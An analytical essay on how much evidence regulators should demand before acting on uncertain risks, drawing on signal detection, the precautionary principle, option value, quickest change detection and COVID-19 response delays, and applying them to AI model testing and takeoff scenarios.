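Better evidence can reduce both false alarms and misses because it moves the whole ROC curve. A stricter standard only moves the decision to a different point on the same curve, with fewer false alarms and more misses. Swets and colleagues illustrate this trade-off with breast X-rays. Suppose a radiologist who orders further examinations when the probability of cancer is above 5 per cent finds 80 of every 100 cancers but gives false alarms to 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2 per cent might find 95 of every 100 cancers but give false alarms to 50 of every 100 healthy women. Whether the lower threshold is better depends on the consequences of missed cancers and false alarms, and on how common the disease is.

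In one experiment, researchers improved the trade-off between finding cancers and raising false alarms. Six general radiologists first read 118 X-rays in their usual way. Months later they read them again with a checklist of features to rate, and a formula turned their ratings into a probability of cancer. If their false-alarm rate stayed at 20 per cent, they would now find 80 per cent of cancers instead of 67. Alternatively, they could still find 67 per cent and reduce false alarms from 20 per cent to 8.

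The ratings were the radiologists' own judgements of what they saw, and no outsider had verified them. The formula still made them more useful by giving each one its proper weight. But the researchers needed 100 earlier X-rays with known diagnoses to work out the weights. People who judge AI risks have no comparable collection of models that everyone agrees were dangerous or harmless.

In the worked example, suppose a better test moves the two bell curves two standard deviations apart instead of one. With $1 million checks, the best cutoff still catches 93 per cent of dangerous models, but the false alarm rate falls from 67 per cent to 30 per cent and the average cost falls to $3.01 million. With $20 million checks, the best policy catches 39 per cent of dangerous models instead of 2 per cent, at an average cost of $4.63 million. In either case, the developer could pay up to about $360,000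 per model for the better test, provided the result came in time. But if the developer still allowed only 1 per cent false alarms, the average cost of using the better test with $1 million checks would be $4.10 million, which is more than the average cost of using the weaker test with a sensible cutoff.

A strict standard can improve the evidence by giving people who want a restriction a reason to run better tests, but only if they are able to run them. When the developer controls access to the system and everyone else bears the burden of proof, the developer is best placed to produce the evidence but has the least reason to do so.

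Better tests can also be expensive. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) discusses studies of whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer in rats. In any given study, a stricter statistical standard reduces false alarms but increases misses. Using more animals would reduce both, but a two-year study of 200 rats already cost about $3 million. With 50 rats at each dose, such a study cannot detect a chemical that gives cancer to one extra rat in a hundred. A regulator who treated the lack of a significant result as evidence of safety might therefore allow a dose that would harm a great many people.

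### Who decides how much proof is enough?

Choosing values for C and L in the formula means deciding how much various people's losses matter. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot avoid such decisions, because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis. Somebody has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and "how sure we need to be" depends on how serious a mistake would be. People should demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

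One objection is that scientists should only report how probable a hypothesis is and leave others to decide what to do. Rudner replied that stating a probability also means accepting a hypothesis, namely that the probability is correct. His reply is not very convincing, because reporting 4 per cent when 5 would be more accurate usually does little harm, while declaring a poisonous drug safe may kill people. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers.

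Douglas's better answer is that value judgements can enter before anyone calculates a probability. A dioxin study that Dow Chemical's toxicologists published in 1978 became central to regulation. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers three times, in 1978, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 at the paper industry's request, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. The seven experts who did the 1990 count disagreed so much that they settled cases by majority vote. Their results led Maine to relax its rules.

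The more borderline growths a pathologist calls cancerous, the fewer cancers they will miss and the more false alarms they will raise. To limit bias, studies usually hide which animals received the chemical, but in this one the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers, so the pathologists could tell. The tumour counts therefore depended on judgements about doubtful cases, even though they came from a controlled experiment. AI testers must make a similar choice when a model writes attack code that almost works and they have to record a success or a failure.

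A verifiability requirement also fixes how many misses to accept for each false alarm avoided, though a regulator who adopts one may believe that it keeps values out of the decision. Kaivanto and Steel show how to work backwards from a standard to the values that would justify it. In the worked example, allowing only 1 per cent false alarms makes sense for someone who thinks the checks avert losses of about four times their cost, but if the checks cost $1 million, they avert losses of 50 times their cost. Kaivanto and Steel add that people may have adopted their standard out of habit or convenience, and so may not hold the values it implies.

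### When nobody knows the odds or the stakes

Doctors can count cases of tuberculosis, but for a new technology p and L may both be guesses. People can sometimes agree on a precaution even when their guesses differ. In the forecasting tournament on extinction from AI, the median expert put the risk at 3 per cent and the median forecaster at 0.38 per cent. If a precaution would halve the risk, the expert should accept it at any cost up to 1.5 per cent of the loss, and the forecaster at any cost up to 0.19 per cent. Both should accept a precaution that costs less than 0.19 per cent of the loss and reject one that costs more than 1.5 per cent, so their disagreement matters only when the cost is between those limits.

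Supporters of the precautionary principle offer it as a guide when even such rough numbers are missing. It has many versions. The one in the 1992 Rio Declaration is close to the version already described, but requires only cost-effective measures. It rules out demanding complete certainty but does not specify how much evidence is enough. The 1998 Wingspread Declaration, issued by a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists, does not mention cost. It calls for precautions against threats of harm even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and it places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

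In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) objects that the strong form of the principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option creates some risk. For example, if a regulator keeps a new medicine off the market until its maker proves it safe, some patients may die of the disease it would have treated. Sunstein argues that people overlook this because they notice losses more than missed gains, think of nature as harmless and worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. They may also focus on how bad an outcome would be and forget how unlikely it is. But Sunstein accepts that even a low risk can justify regulation, as when governments spend heavily to prevent terrorist attacks. He objects to looking at only one of the risks, which in the formula means leaving out part of C.

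In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel describes a dilemma that critics raise against the principle. They say that weak versions are trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions, and that strong versions contradict themselves. For example, giving antibiotics before an operation may prevent a dangerous infection, but it may also help resistant bacteria evolve. A rule against anything that might cause serious harm would count against both giving the antibiotics and withholding them. Requiring a minimum amount of evidence before the principle applies does not solve the problem, because the evidence about resistance may also meet that requirement.

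Steel's solution is proportionality. The version of the precautionary principle that justifies a precaution must not also count against it, and decision-makers should prefer the cheapest precaution that passes this test. A critical review of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes how Steel applies this to climate change. Many millions of people could suffer severely from a warmer climate, which Steel considers a catastrophe. An effective carbon tax would reduce world output by an estimated 1 to 3.5 per cent by 2050, but Steel does not consider this a catastrophe. A rule to take precautions against possible catastrophes therefore supports the tax and does not count against it.

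This answers the charge of contradiction only if people can agree on what a catastrophe is, and the reviewer objects that Steel never defines one. *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023) notes that vagueness is a common complaint about the principle in general.

The reviewer also worries about counting the same harm two or three times, since Steel wants both the science and the rules for using it to be precautionary. In the worked example, a cautious scientist might double every estimate of danger because missing a real danger would do so much harm. If the developer then applied the 2 per cent threshold, which already accounts for that harm, the checks would start at a true probability of 1 per cent. Scientists can avoid this by reporting their best estimate and saying how they handled doubtful cases, so that the decision-maker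 allows for the stakes only once.

Another proposal is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Stephen Gardiner limits this rule to cases where nobody knows the probabilities, the precaution is sure to prevent a catastrophe and requires giving up very little, and every alternative might lead to one. Steel points out that most decision rules agree in such easy cases, so we learn little from them about what to do when a precaution requires giving up a lot or might fail.

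For catastrophes, the formula seems to justify any cost if L is large enough. If L includes the lives of all future generations, C/(eL) is close to zero, and even a tiny probability of danger would justify an enormous cost. Kaivanto and Steel show that if the base rate is close enough to zero, the best cutoff becomes extremely strict for any finite cost of a mistake. This result helps only if L has a limit. When the danger is rare and the loss is large, halving p has almost the same effect on the cutoff as halving L, so someone can offset a probability half as high by imagining a loss twice as large.

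An unlimited L also makes the warning irrelevant. As L grows, the best cutoff falls towards zero, so a decision-maker should take the precaution whether or not anyone has given a warning, and no ordinary evidence of safety could justify lifting it. Evidence can therefore affect the decision only if L is limited, and choosing that limit is another value judgement.

A precaution can also make a catastrophe more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that restricting AI development would increase the risk of extinction. If they are right, e is negative for such restrictions, and a larger L strengthens the case against them. The size of the loss therefore cannot determine whether to act, and the decision-maker also needs evidence about whether the precaution would raise or lower the risk.

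## When is it worth waiting for better evidence?

A decision-maker who can wait can learn more before deciding, an option that the threshold C/(eL) leaves out. Waiting avoids the cost of precautions that would have proved unnecessary, but it lets some harm happen in the meantime.

### What waiting is worth

Economists call the value of being able to decide later "option value". In environmental economics, the idea goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and a paper Claude Henry published the same year. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) sets out the basic model, in which an authority must choose whether to develop or preserve a tract of land. Development cannot be undone, but if the authority preserves the land now, it can choose again later, when it will know how much each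 use is worth.

In an invented example, developing a piece of land now brings in $10 million immediately. The developed land will later prove to be worth either $100 million more than preserved land or $60 million less, with equal probability. That is an average gain of $20 million, so developing now is worth an average of $30 million in total. An authority that waits gives up the initial $10 million but will develop only if developed land proves to be worth more, and a 50% chance of gaining $100 million is worth $50 million. It should therefore wait, even though developing now looks profitable.

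The option value is the difference between choosing after the news and choosing before it:

E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P]).

Here D and P are the later benefits of developed and preserved land, and E means the expected value. In the example, the formula gives $50 million minus $20 million, or $30 million. The result is never negative, because someone who learns more can always ignore the new information. It also doesn't depend on any dislike of risk.

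Fisher stresses that waiting has option value only if the decision-maker learns something by it. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis also treats the opportunity to learn as a condition. A regulator therefore gains no option value by waiting for hard evidence that nobody is gathering.

For AI, the same reasoning supports postponing whichever step is harder to undo. Publishing a model's weights is like developing the land because it cannot be reversed, whereas an AI developer that withholds them can still publish later. So the developer might do well to wait even if it expected publication to do more good than harm.

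### Precautions also sink costs

A precaution can be irreversible too. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) gives the example of a power company that has to install scrubbers to clean its smoke. If the pollution turns out to be harmless, the company can't get its money back. Sunk costs like these are a reason to wait for better evidence, even though the risk of permanent damage is a reason to act before the evidence is complete.

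Pindyck's basic model has a permanent cut in emissions, whose cost is entirely sunk, and a social cost of pollution that drifts unpredictably. Without uncertainty, society should make the cut once its benefits equal its cost. With uncertainty, the benefits must exceed the cost by a factor of γ/(γ − 1), where γ is the positive solution of

½σ²γ(γ − 1) + αγ − r = 0.

In this equation, r is the discount rate, α is the trend in the social cost and σ is its volatility. If r is 4 per cent a year, α is zero and σ is 20 per cent, then γ is 2, and the benefits must be twice the cost. If σ is 40 per cent, they must be 3.7 times the cost. So greater uncertainty is a reason to wait longer, though supporters of the precautionary principle usually conclude the opposite.

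However, the conclusion depends on the model. Saphores and Carr found that society should curb emissions immediately if uncertainty about the environment itself is large enough. When that uncertainty is small, the two kinds of irreversibility have opposing effects and there is no simple rule. Charles Kolstad had found a similar ambiguity in a 1992 model that Pindyck summarises. If the precaution has no sunk costs, people who expect to learn faster should pollute less at the start. If it has some, expecting to learn faster could justify either more or less initial pollution. In *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, Kolstad (1996) describes the choice as one between polluting too little now and investing too little in pollution control.

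In arguments about AI, some people fear a release that nobody can recall, and others fear a rule that permanently ends a useful product. Both may be right that the loss they fear is irreversible, so they need to compare the sizes of the two losses.

### How late can the evidence come?

In the earlier example, each of the developer's models has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous. Checks cost $1 million and avert $50 million of damage if the model is dangerous. Suppose perfect evidence will arrive later, but a share f of the avertable damage will have happened by then.

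If the developer runs the checks now, it averts $2.5 million of damage on average and pays $1 million, a net gain of $1.5 million. If it waits, it will pay for the checks only in the 5 per cent of cases where the model proves dangerous, which costs $50,000 on average. But it will avert only (1 − f) × $2.5 million. Waiting is better when

f < (1 − p)C/(p × eL) = 0.95/2.5 = 38 per cent.

The fraction divides the money that waiting saves on harmless models by the damage at stake. If the damage would build up evenly over two years, waiting for perfect evidence would be worthwhile if it took no more than about 40 weeks. With a 20 per cent chance of danger, waiting would be worthwhile only if it allowed no more than 8 per cent of the avertable damage, or about eight weeks' worth.

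Waiting is most worthwhile when the later evidence will be perfect. If the late test caught only 90 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of harmless ones, the limit would fall from 38 per cent to 27 per cent.

The limit also falls if the developer can stop the precaution early. Suppose it starts the checks now, will have spent a share s of their cost when the evidence arrives, and saves the rest if the model proves harmless. Waiting is then better only when f is less than s × 38 per cent. If half the money can be saved, the limit is 19 per cent. If s is zero, waiting is never better. This comparison includes both of Pindyck's irreversibilities, since f measures how much damage becomes permanent during the wait and s measures how much of the precaution's cost can't be recovered.

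The result reverses when precautions are expensive. If the checks cost $20 million, the developer would not run them on every model anyway, so it loses nothing by waiting for proof. Once the proof arrives, the checks are worth running if they can still avert more than $20 million in damage, which holds for f up to 60 per cent. A verifiability requirement works well here, provided the evidence arrives.

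### How long does detection take?

So far we have taken the date of the evidence as given. The theory of quickest detection deals with how long evidence takes to build up when a series of observations changes at an unknown moment and an observer wants to detect the change quickly without raising too many false alarms.

The theory began in factories, where Walter Shewhart's control charts raised an alarm when a single measurement fell outside fixed limits (Veeravalli and Banerjee, *Quickest Change Detection*, 2012). The charts ignored earlier measurements, so they could be very slow to detect a small change. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence from successive measurements, so that evidence too weak to raise an alarm by itself could still contribute to one. In his method, CUSUM, each observation adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio to a running total. The total resets to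 zero whenever it would turn negative, and the alarm sounds when it passes a threshold.

In 1963, Albert Shiryaev showed that if people know how likely the change is in each period, the best rule is to keep updating the probability that it has already happened and raise the alarm when that probability reaches a set level. Gary Lorden made no assumption about when the change would come and judged each method by its worst expected delay. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, this approach produced the first proof, in 1971, that CUSUM is close to the best possible method when false alarms must be very rare.

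For such methods, the average delay is roughly

ln(average time between false alarms) / (information gained per period).

The unit of information is the nat. One nat of evidence multiplies the odds of danger by e, about 2.72. An expert alarm with a likelihood ratio of 3 provides ln 3, or about 1.1 nats, and two independent alarms of that strength provide about 2.2.

Suppose a regulator will accept one false alarm every ten years, or 520 weeks. An alarm then requires about 6.25 nats of evidence, the natural logarithm of 520. Soft evidence, such as staff reports and trends in test scores, might yield 0.25 nats a week from the day the danger begins, which would lead to an alarm after about 25 weeks. Replicated tests might yield 2 nats a week but start 40 weeks later. They would reach the threshold about three weeks after that, so the alarm would come after about 43 weeks.

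The two are equally fast when the hard evidence lags by

6.25 × (1/0.25 − 1/2) ≈ 22 weeks.

If replication takes less than that, a regulator who waits for it will find out sooner than one who uses soft evidence alone. The regulator can also use both. If the hard evidence starts arriving after 20 weeks, it leads to an alarm in week 23 by itself, or in week 21 when added to the soft evidence already gathered.

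A stricter limit on false alarms adds little delay. Allowing one false alarm per century instead of one per decade delays the soft alarm by nine weeks and the hard alarm by one week. Someone who distrusts soft evidence could therefore demand much more of it instead of excluding it.

This assumes that the soft stream yields 0.25 nats a week. If the same experts repeat the same worry every Monday, they add no information after the first week. If the soft stream yields less than about 0.15 nats a week, the hard stream is faster despite its 40-week delay. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) notes that detection delay is inversely proportional to the information, so faint changes take a long time to detect. In an example from Veeravalli and Banerjee, the average of a series rises by a tenth of its standard deviation. The change is invisible to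 the eye, and Shiryaev's method needed about 500 observations after the change to detect it.

The basic theory also requires people to know what the evidence looks like before and after the change. *Robust Quickest Change Detection in Non-Stationary Processes* (2023) partly removes the need to know what it looks like afterwards by designing the alarm for the least favourable change that might occur. This alarm still detected aircraft arrivals after an average of 10.8 seconds, with one false alarm in 35 flights. A regulator would still need a record of how often AI experts raise concerns when nothing is wrong, because it cannot set the false-alarm rate without one.

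Real detectors can be far slower than the formula suggests. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) tested programs that watch a language model's output for the moment it starts making things up. With one false alarm allowed per 100 tokens (words or parts of words), the theoretical minimum delay was 1.3 tokens. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens when they caught the problem, but they caught it in fewer than a third of cases. Counting the missed cases too, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens, mainly because the detectors used less than a quarter of the information in the data. The theoretical minimum is uncertain because it comes from a simplified statistical model that fits the data badly. Still, a committee reading staff reports probably also misses much of the information available, so it would probably take longer than 25 weeks.

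### When the danger keeps growing

The harm from a delay depends on how the danger develops in the meantime. Suppose the danger causes $1 million of harm a week at first, and a precaution stops it completely on the day of the alarm. The table compares acting on the soft alarm in week 25 with waiting for the hard alarm in week 43.

| Weekly harm | Total by week 25 | Total by week 43 | Extra harm from the later alarm |
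|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stays level | $25m | $43m | $18m |
| Doubles every 26 weeks | $36m | $81m | $45m |
| Doubles every 13 weeks | $52m | $167m | $115m |
| Doubles every 8 weeks | $89m | $467m | $378m |

The 18 weeks between the alarms cost 21 times as much in the last row as in the first. *Quickest detection with exponential penalty for delay* (Poor, 1998) reworked the theory so that the penalty for delay grows exponentially rather than linearly. *A Note on Sequential Detection with Exponential Penalty for the Delay* (Beibel, 2000) notes that this may suit losses that also grow exponentially. Such growth makes a stricter limit on false alarms more expensive. Going from one false alarm per decade to one per century costs the user of soft evidence about $9 million if the harm stays level, and about $45 million if it doubles every 13 weeks.

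But a growing danger may also be easier to see. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (2021) applies a version of CUSUM to pandemic data, where the running total stayed near zero before a new wave and then rose almost vertically. If the soft evidence in the example doubled every 13 weeks along with the harm, the alarm would come after 16 weeks instead of 25. The harm by then would be $25 million, the same as if the danger had not grown, because the harm and the evidence would build up together. The replicated tests would still not start until week 40, when the harm would have reached about $140 million. Rapid growth therefore adds the most harm when part of the delay is fixed, such as the time a second laboratory needs to get access to a model.

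Waiting can lose little even when harm is growing fast, provided a later precaution can still stop it completely. If the harm doubles every 13 weeks for three years, only 0.2 per cent of it occurs in the first 43 weeks, so a regulator who stops it in week 43 prevents almost all of it. If the harm stays level for the same three years, 28 per cent has already occurred by then. The case for acting early is much stronger if a late precaution can only hold the harm at the level it has reached. With the same doubling, weekly harm then stays at almost four times its original level if the regulator acts on the soft alarm, and at ten times if the regulator waits for the hard one. An attack tool that thousands of people have already copied is closer to the case where harm can only be held level.

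The doubling times are invented, and people disagree sharply about the real ones. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects this is the main reason people still disagree about the risk from AI, now that even many sceptics expect very capable systems soon. Some expect a fast takeoff, in which AI that has fully automated AI research becomes vastly superhuman within months, then needs only months, weeks or days to develop technologies that would have taken people centuries. In a slow takeoff, AI must first automate physical work too, including making its own hardware, which takes years and leaves visible signs along the way. Cotra thinks most sceptics expect no takeoff at all, and believe AI will only speed up research somewhat or keep it from slowing down.

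If the sceptics are right, a lag of 40 weeks does little harm, and it is reasonable to require verifiable evidence. In a slow takeoff, the lag does more harm, but both kinds of evidence have time to build up. In a fast takeoff, the transition could be over before anyone completes the first replication, so a regulator who insisted on waiting for one would in effect have decided never to act.

Soft evidence might not help the regulator in a fast takeoff either. If little changes before the jump, the early signals contain little information about it, and even an immediate alarm may leave no time to respond. The regulator would have to put any precaution in place beforehand, and would again have to decide by the simple threshold, using a value of p based on judgement.

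### The dilemma of control

In 1980 the British historian of science David Collingridge described the same difficulty for technology in general. While a technology is new, society can still control it but doesn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are clear, control is "costly and slow", because people and businesses have come to depend on the technology. In the break-even above, f and C both rise while the regulator waits for p to become clearer.

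Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that many people cite the dilemma but few engage with Collingridge's answer to it. Collingridge advised society to favour decisions that it can correct quickly and cheaply, and to keep several technical options open. Collingridge did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. Where nobody knows how much a correction would cost, society should prefer options with low fixed costs, so that it loses less if it has chosen badly. Collingridge was especially wary of projects that take years to build and need a lot of capital and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power stations and the US space shuttle.

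Critics object that Collingridge separates technology too sharply from society, and that people can often reshape a technology while it is still developing. Collingridge wanted the people a technology affects to have a say, but Genus and Stirling point out that he never explained how to identify them or how they could get their way against powerful interests.

Experience since 1980 also counts against the strongest form of the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that a new technology often does harm in a familiar way. Regulators facing a new kind of engine, for example, already know what its exhaust gases do to people's lungs. The possible accidents of nuclear power, Collingridge's leading example, were hard to predict, but there were few plants and their operators could build in several layers of protection. In the 1970s, biologists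 paused early experiments with recombinant DNA while experts assessed the risk, then resumed them under stricter laboratory rules. The pause delayed research, but it had option value because it could end as soon as people had learned enough. According to the article, however, nobody can be certain whether the experts had judged the risk correctly or were lucky.

In many of the successes, control came late. Millions of polluting cars were on the road before governments made manufacturers clean up the exhaust. The article counts late control as a success only where the damage does not suddenly become much worse or permanent before the rules take effect.

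The article places AI among the hard cases because the name covers many capabilities whose effects depend on what people do with them. Waiting for solid evidence about AI as a whole could take a very long time, but evidence about a narrower danger may come much sooner. For example, security experts already know how attackers exploit flaws in hospital software, and they can test a model's ability to find such flaws on copies of the software before anyone uses the model against a hospital.

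## What did waiting for confirmation cost in pandemics, and what did false alarms cost?

In an epidemic, researchers can estimate how much harm a week of waiting caused, because they can count cases and deaths afterwards. They can also compare waiting with false alarms, since governments have prepared for at least one pandemic that never came. The best-documented case of waiting is COVID-19, where dated records show what officials knew at each step.

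### The warnings of early 2020

In late December 2019, doctors in Wuhan, China, noticed patients with unexplained pneumonia. Many had visited the same seafood market, which suggested that they had caught something from the animals there. But the Independent Panel's *COVID-19* (2021), a review requested by the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO), describes a family in which the mother had been to the market but her husband and son had not. All three had similar chest scans. The disease had probably passed between them, but a single family was weak evidence that it spread between people. Hospitals could still have isolated every such patient, which would have done little harm if the disease had turned out not to be contagious.

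WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December. Its first public notice, on 5 January, listed 44 patients, 11 of them severely ill, and reported "no evidence of significant human-to-human transmission" (WHO, 2020). Nobody had yet announced the cause, and WHO advised against restricting travel or trade. Health departments in Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan took many preventive measures without waiting to learn the cause, according to Avian Flu Diary's *WHO DON Statement On Pneumonia of Unknown Cause* (2020), a blog post from the same day.

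A week later, Chinese scientists had published the virus's genome, so laboratories elsewhere could build a test. There was still no proof, such as infected nurses, that the virus spread between people. WHO's *COVID-19* (2020), a notice dated 12 January, reported no infected health workers and "no clear evidence" of such spread. On 14 January a WHO official told a press briefing that limited spread was "certainly possible", judging by similar viruses. WHO tweeted the same day that Chinese investigators had found no clear evidence of it, according to a timeline it published later (WHO, 2020). Both statements were accurate, but the tweet left out the official's judgement, and a reader could easily take it to mean that the virus did not spread between people. WHO did act on that judgement to some extent. KFF's *WHO Warns Of 'Limited' Human-To-Human Transmission Of New Coronavirus In China* quotes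 a Reuters report that WHO was warning hospitals everywhere.

Chinese experts confirmed the spread on 20 January and said that health workers had caught the virus. Some of the delay had nothing to do with science. The Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China* describes gaps in what China told other countries and the authorities' attempts to discipline people who shared information.

On 22 and 23 January 2020, 15 independent experts met to advise WHO's director-general on whether to declare a "public health emergency of international concern". This was then the highest alert under the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on diseases that cross borders. The experts knew of 557 confirmed cases and 17 deaths in China, and had a preliminary estimate that each patient infected 1.4 to 2.5 others. The committee split evenly. Its chair said in Down To Earth's *'Neither severity,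 source nor extent of virus' transmission completely known yet'* (2020) that half the members pointed to the rising number of cases, while the others thought it too early because few cases had appeared outside China. WHO's statement after the meeting (2020) says several members hesitated because the alert was "restrictive and binary". The committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate level, and meanwhile advised every country to prepare to find and isolate cases and trace contacts.

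The Independent Panel thinks the outbreak probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January. One criterion is a significant risk of international spread, which does not require proof that the virus has already spread widely. So the committee members who wanted to wait may have asked for more evidence than the rules required.

WHO declared the emergency on 30 January, when it knew of 7,711 confirmed cases in China and 83 in 18 other countries (98 by its later count). WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2020) records that the committee believed countries could still interrupt the spread by isolating cases, tracing contacts and keeping people apart. The committee did not recommend travel restrictions.

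Most governments did little until March, when the virus was spreading locally or their hospitals had begun to fill. In February they could have bought protective equipment, tested more widely and traced contacts. The Independent Panel calls February "a lost month". It says governments failed to act because they did not appreciate the threat or know how to respond, and because "wait and see" seemed less burdensome than acting while the consequences were uncertain. WHO first called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, when countries had reported 118,000 cases.

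Confirming that the virus spread between people took about three weeks from the day WHO learned of the outbreak, and disagreement within the committee delayed the emergency declaration by another week. Almost six more weeks passed before WHO called the outbreak a pandemic. In many countries, most of the delay therefore came after the emergency declaration. Declaring the emergency a week earlier might have changed little for governments that were waiting to see patients in their own hospitals.

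The Panel compared 28 countries and found that those that acted early fared much better than those that waited. But it chose the countries partly by their death rates, and those that acted early also differed in other ways. Several had built strong outbreak-control systems after the SARS epidemic of 2003, which would have helped them whenever they acted.

### Why the official count ran late

Governments that waited for case numbers to rise were relying on a measure that lagged behind the spread of infection. *Effect of changing case definitions for COVID-19 on the epidemic curve* (Tsang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes China's first national case definition, issued on 15 January, which was very narrow. For a case to be confirmed, the patient needed a link to Wuhan or its markets and four clinical signs of viral pneumonia, and a laboratory had to sequence the whole genome of the virus and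 find a close match. Doctors therefore could not confirm mild cases or cases caught from someone outside Wuhan.

The authorities repeatedly loosened the definition. From 18 January a quicker genetic test was enough, and from 27 January a link to other affected areas counted too. In February, Hubei province, which includes Wuhan, began counting patients diagnosed from lung scans without a laboratory test. *Control strategies against COVID-19 in China* links that change to a backlog of tests.

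Tsang and colleagues fitted a model of exponential growth to the case numbers and estimated that three of the changes to China's case definition multiplied the share of infections counted by 7.1, 2.8 and 4.2, or more than eightyfold in total. China eventually confirmed 114 Wuhan patients who had fallen ill by 1 January. The model's estimate under the broadest definition, with enough tests, is about 11,000 (95 per cent interval 7,000 to 21,000). For all of China up to 20 February, the estimate is 232,000 cases (161,000 to 359,000), compared with 55,508 confirmed.

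The exact size of the gap is uncertain. *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China* (Lai, Ruktanonchai and colleagues, 2020) estimates only about 114,000 cases in total by the end of February. *Transmission dynamics and control measures of COVID-19 outbreak in China* estimates that doctors detected 3.5 per cent of cases before 19 January and 37 per cent afterwards. All three models imply that the official count was far too low.

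Early in the outbreak, patients waited an average of 12 days between their first symptoms and a laboratory result. Incubation took about five days before that, so a newly confirmed case reflected an infection from about 17 days earlier.

Other countries at first tested only people who had symptoms and had recently been to Wuhan. Most of the cases they found were therefore in travellers, which made it look as if the virus was not spreading locally.

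A changing definition can also exaggerate a danger. Doctors came to count a larger share of infections, and Tsang and colleagues warn that anyone who ignores this will overestimate how fast the epidemic grew.

### Airborne spread and masks

Experts also disagreed about how the virus spread. WHO's *Archived* (2020), an earlier version of its timeline, records that its January advice drew on experience with SARS and MERS, two related diseases. WHO told health workers to guard against droplets and contact, and to take precautions against airborne spread only during procedures that produce a fine mist. In March, WHO told the public on social media that COVID-19 was not airborne.

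That month, 53 of the 61 people at a choir practice in Washington state developed confirmed or probable COVID-19. In July, 239 scientists publicly asked health authorities to recognise airborne spread. WHO then accepted that it might occur in crowded indoor spaces, but did not clearly describe it as a main route until 2021. The burden of proof fell only on those who said the virus was airborne. Opening windows in the meantime would have taken little effort or money.

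There was a better reason to hesitate over masks. In early February WHO's director-general warned of four-to-six-month delays in supplying them, and the Independent Panel estimates that by March manufacturers could not meet 40 per cent of the need. Advising everyone to buy medical masks could have left nurses without any. Cloth masks avoided that problem, but WHO did not advise governments to encourage general mask-wearing until June, even where the virus was widespread.

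The benefit of acting sooner is uncertain. A later randomised trial in 600 Bangladeshi villages found that promoting masks reduced symptomatic infections, confirmed by blood tests, by about 9 per cent. Promotion raised proper mask-wearing from 13 per cent to only 42 per cent, so the effect of everyone wearing a mask could be larger. A smaller Danish trial was inconclusive. A government that waited for the Bangladeshi result would have gone the whole first year of the pandemic without promoting masks, although doing so was cheap once there were enough of them.

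### What would earlier action have saved?

Lai and colleagues simulated the epidemic in 340 Chinese cities, using mobile phone location data to estimate travel between them. They then reran the model with the same measures introduced earlier. Acting one week earlier would have reduced cases by the end of February by 66 per cent (50 to 82), two weeks earlier by 86 per cent (81 to 90) and three weeks earlier by 95 per cent (93 to 97). The ranges in brackets cover the middle half of the simulations. They are narrower than the 95 per cent intervals that other researchers report, so they make the estimates look more certain.

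Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman modelled the US COVID-19 epidemic county by county. They first estimated that earlier action would have prevented 62 per cent of reported infections and 55 per cent of reported deaths, according to the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness' summary, *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States* (2020). In a revised version of the paper, they estimated that acting one week earlier would have prevented 56.5 per cent of infections and 54 per cent of deaths by 3 May.

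Britain's public inquiry into COVID-19 reported in November 2025 that locking down on 23 March 2020 rather than a week earlier had led to 23,000 more deaths in England, according to BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*. This matches the estimate by Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, that locking down a week earlier would have reduced first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600 (95 per cent interval 15,900 to 38,400). They estimated that locking down a week later would have increased them to 132,800. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* also models England, but finds a much larger effect.

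| Model | What it counts | Reduction from acting one week earlier | Doubling time that would give this result |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Lai and colleagues | Cases in China | 66% | 4.5 days |
| Pei and colleagues (revised) | Reported deaths in the US | 54% | 6.2 days |
| Knock and colleagues | Deaths in England | 47% | 7.6 days |
| *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* | Confirmed cases in England | 74% | 3.6 days |

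The last column is a rough calculation from the reductions. *Joint Analysis of the Epidemic Evolution and Human Mobility*, a study of Spain, explains that if an epidemic grows at a constant rate, moving the whole response one doubling time later doubles the number of deaths, and moving it earlier by the same amount halves it. The effect of waiting on deaths therefore depends mostly on how fast the epidemic was growing, which is hard to know when the case count is unreliable.

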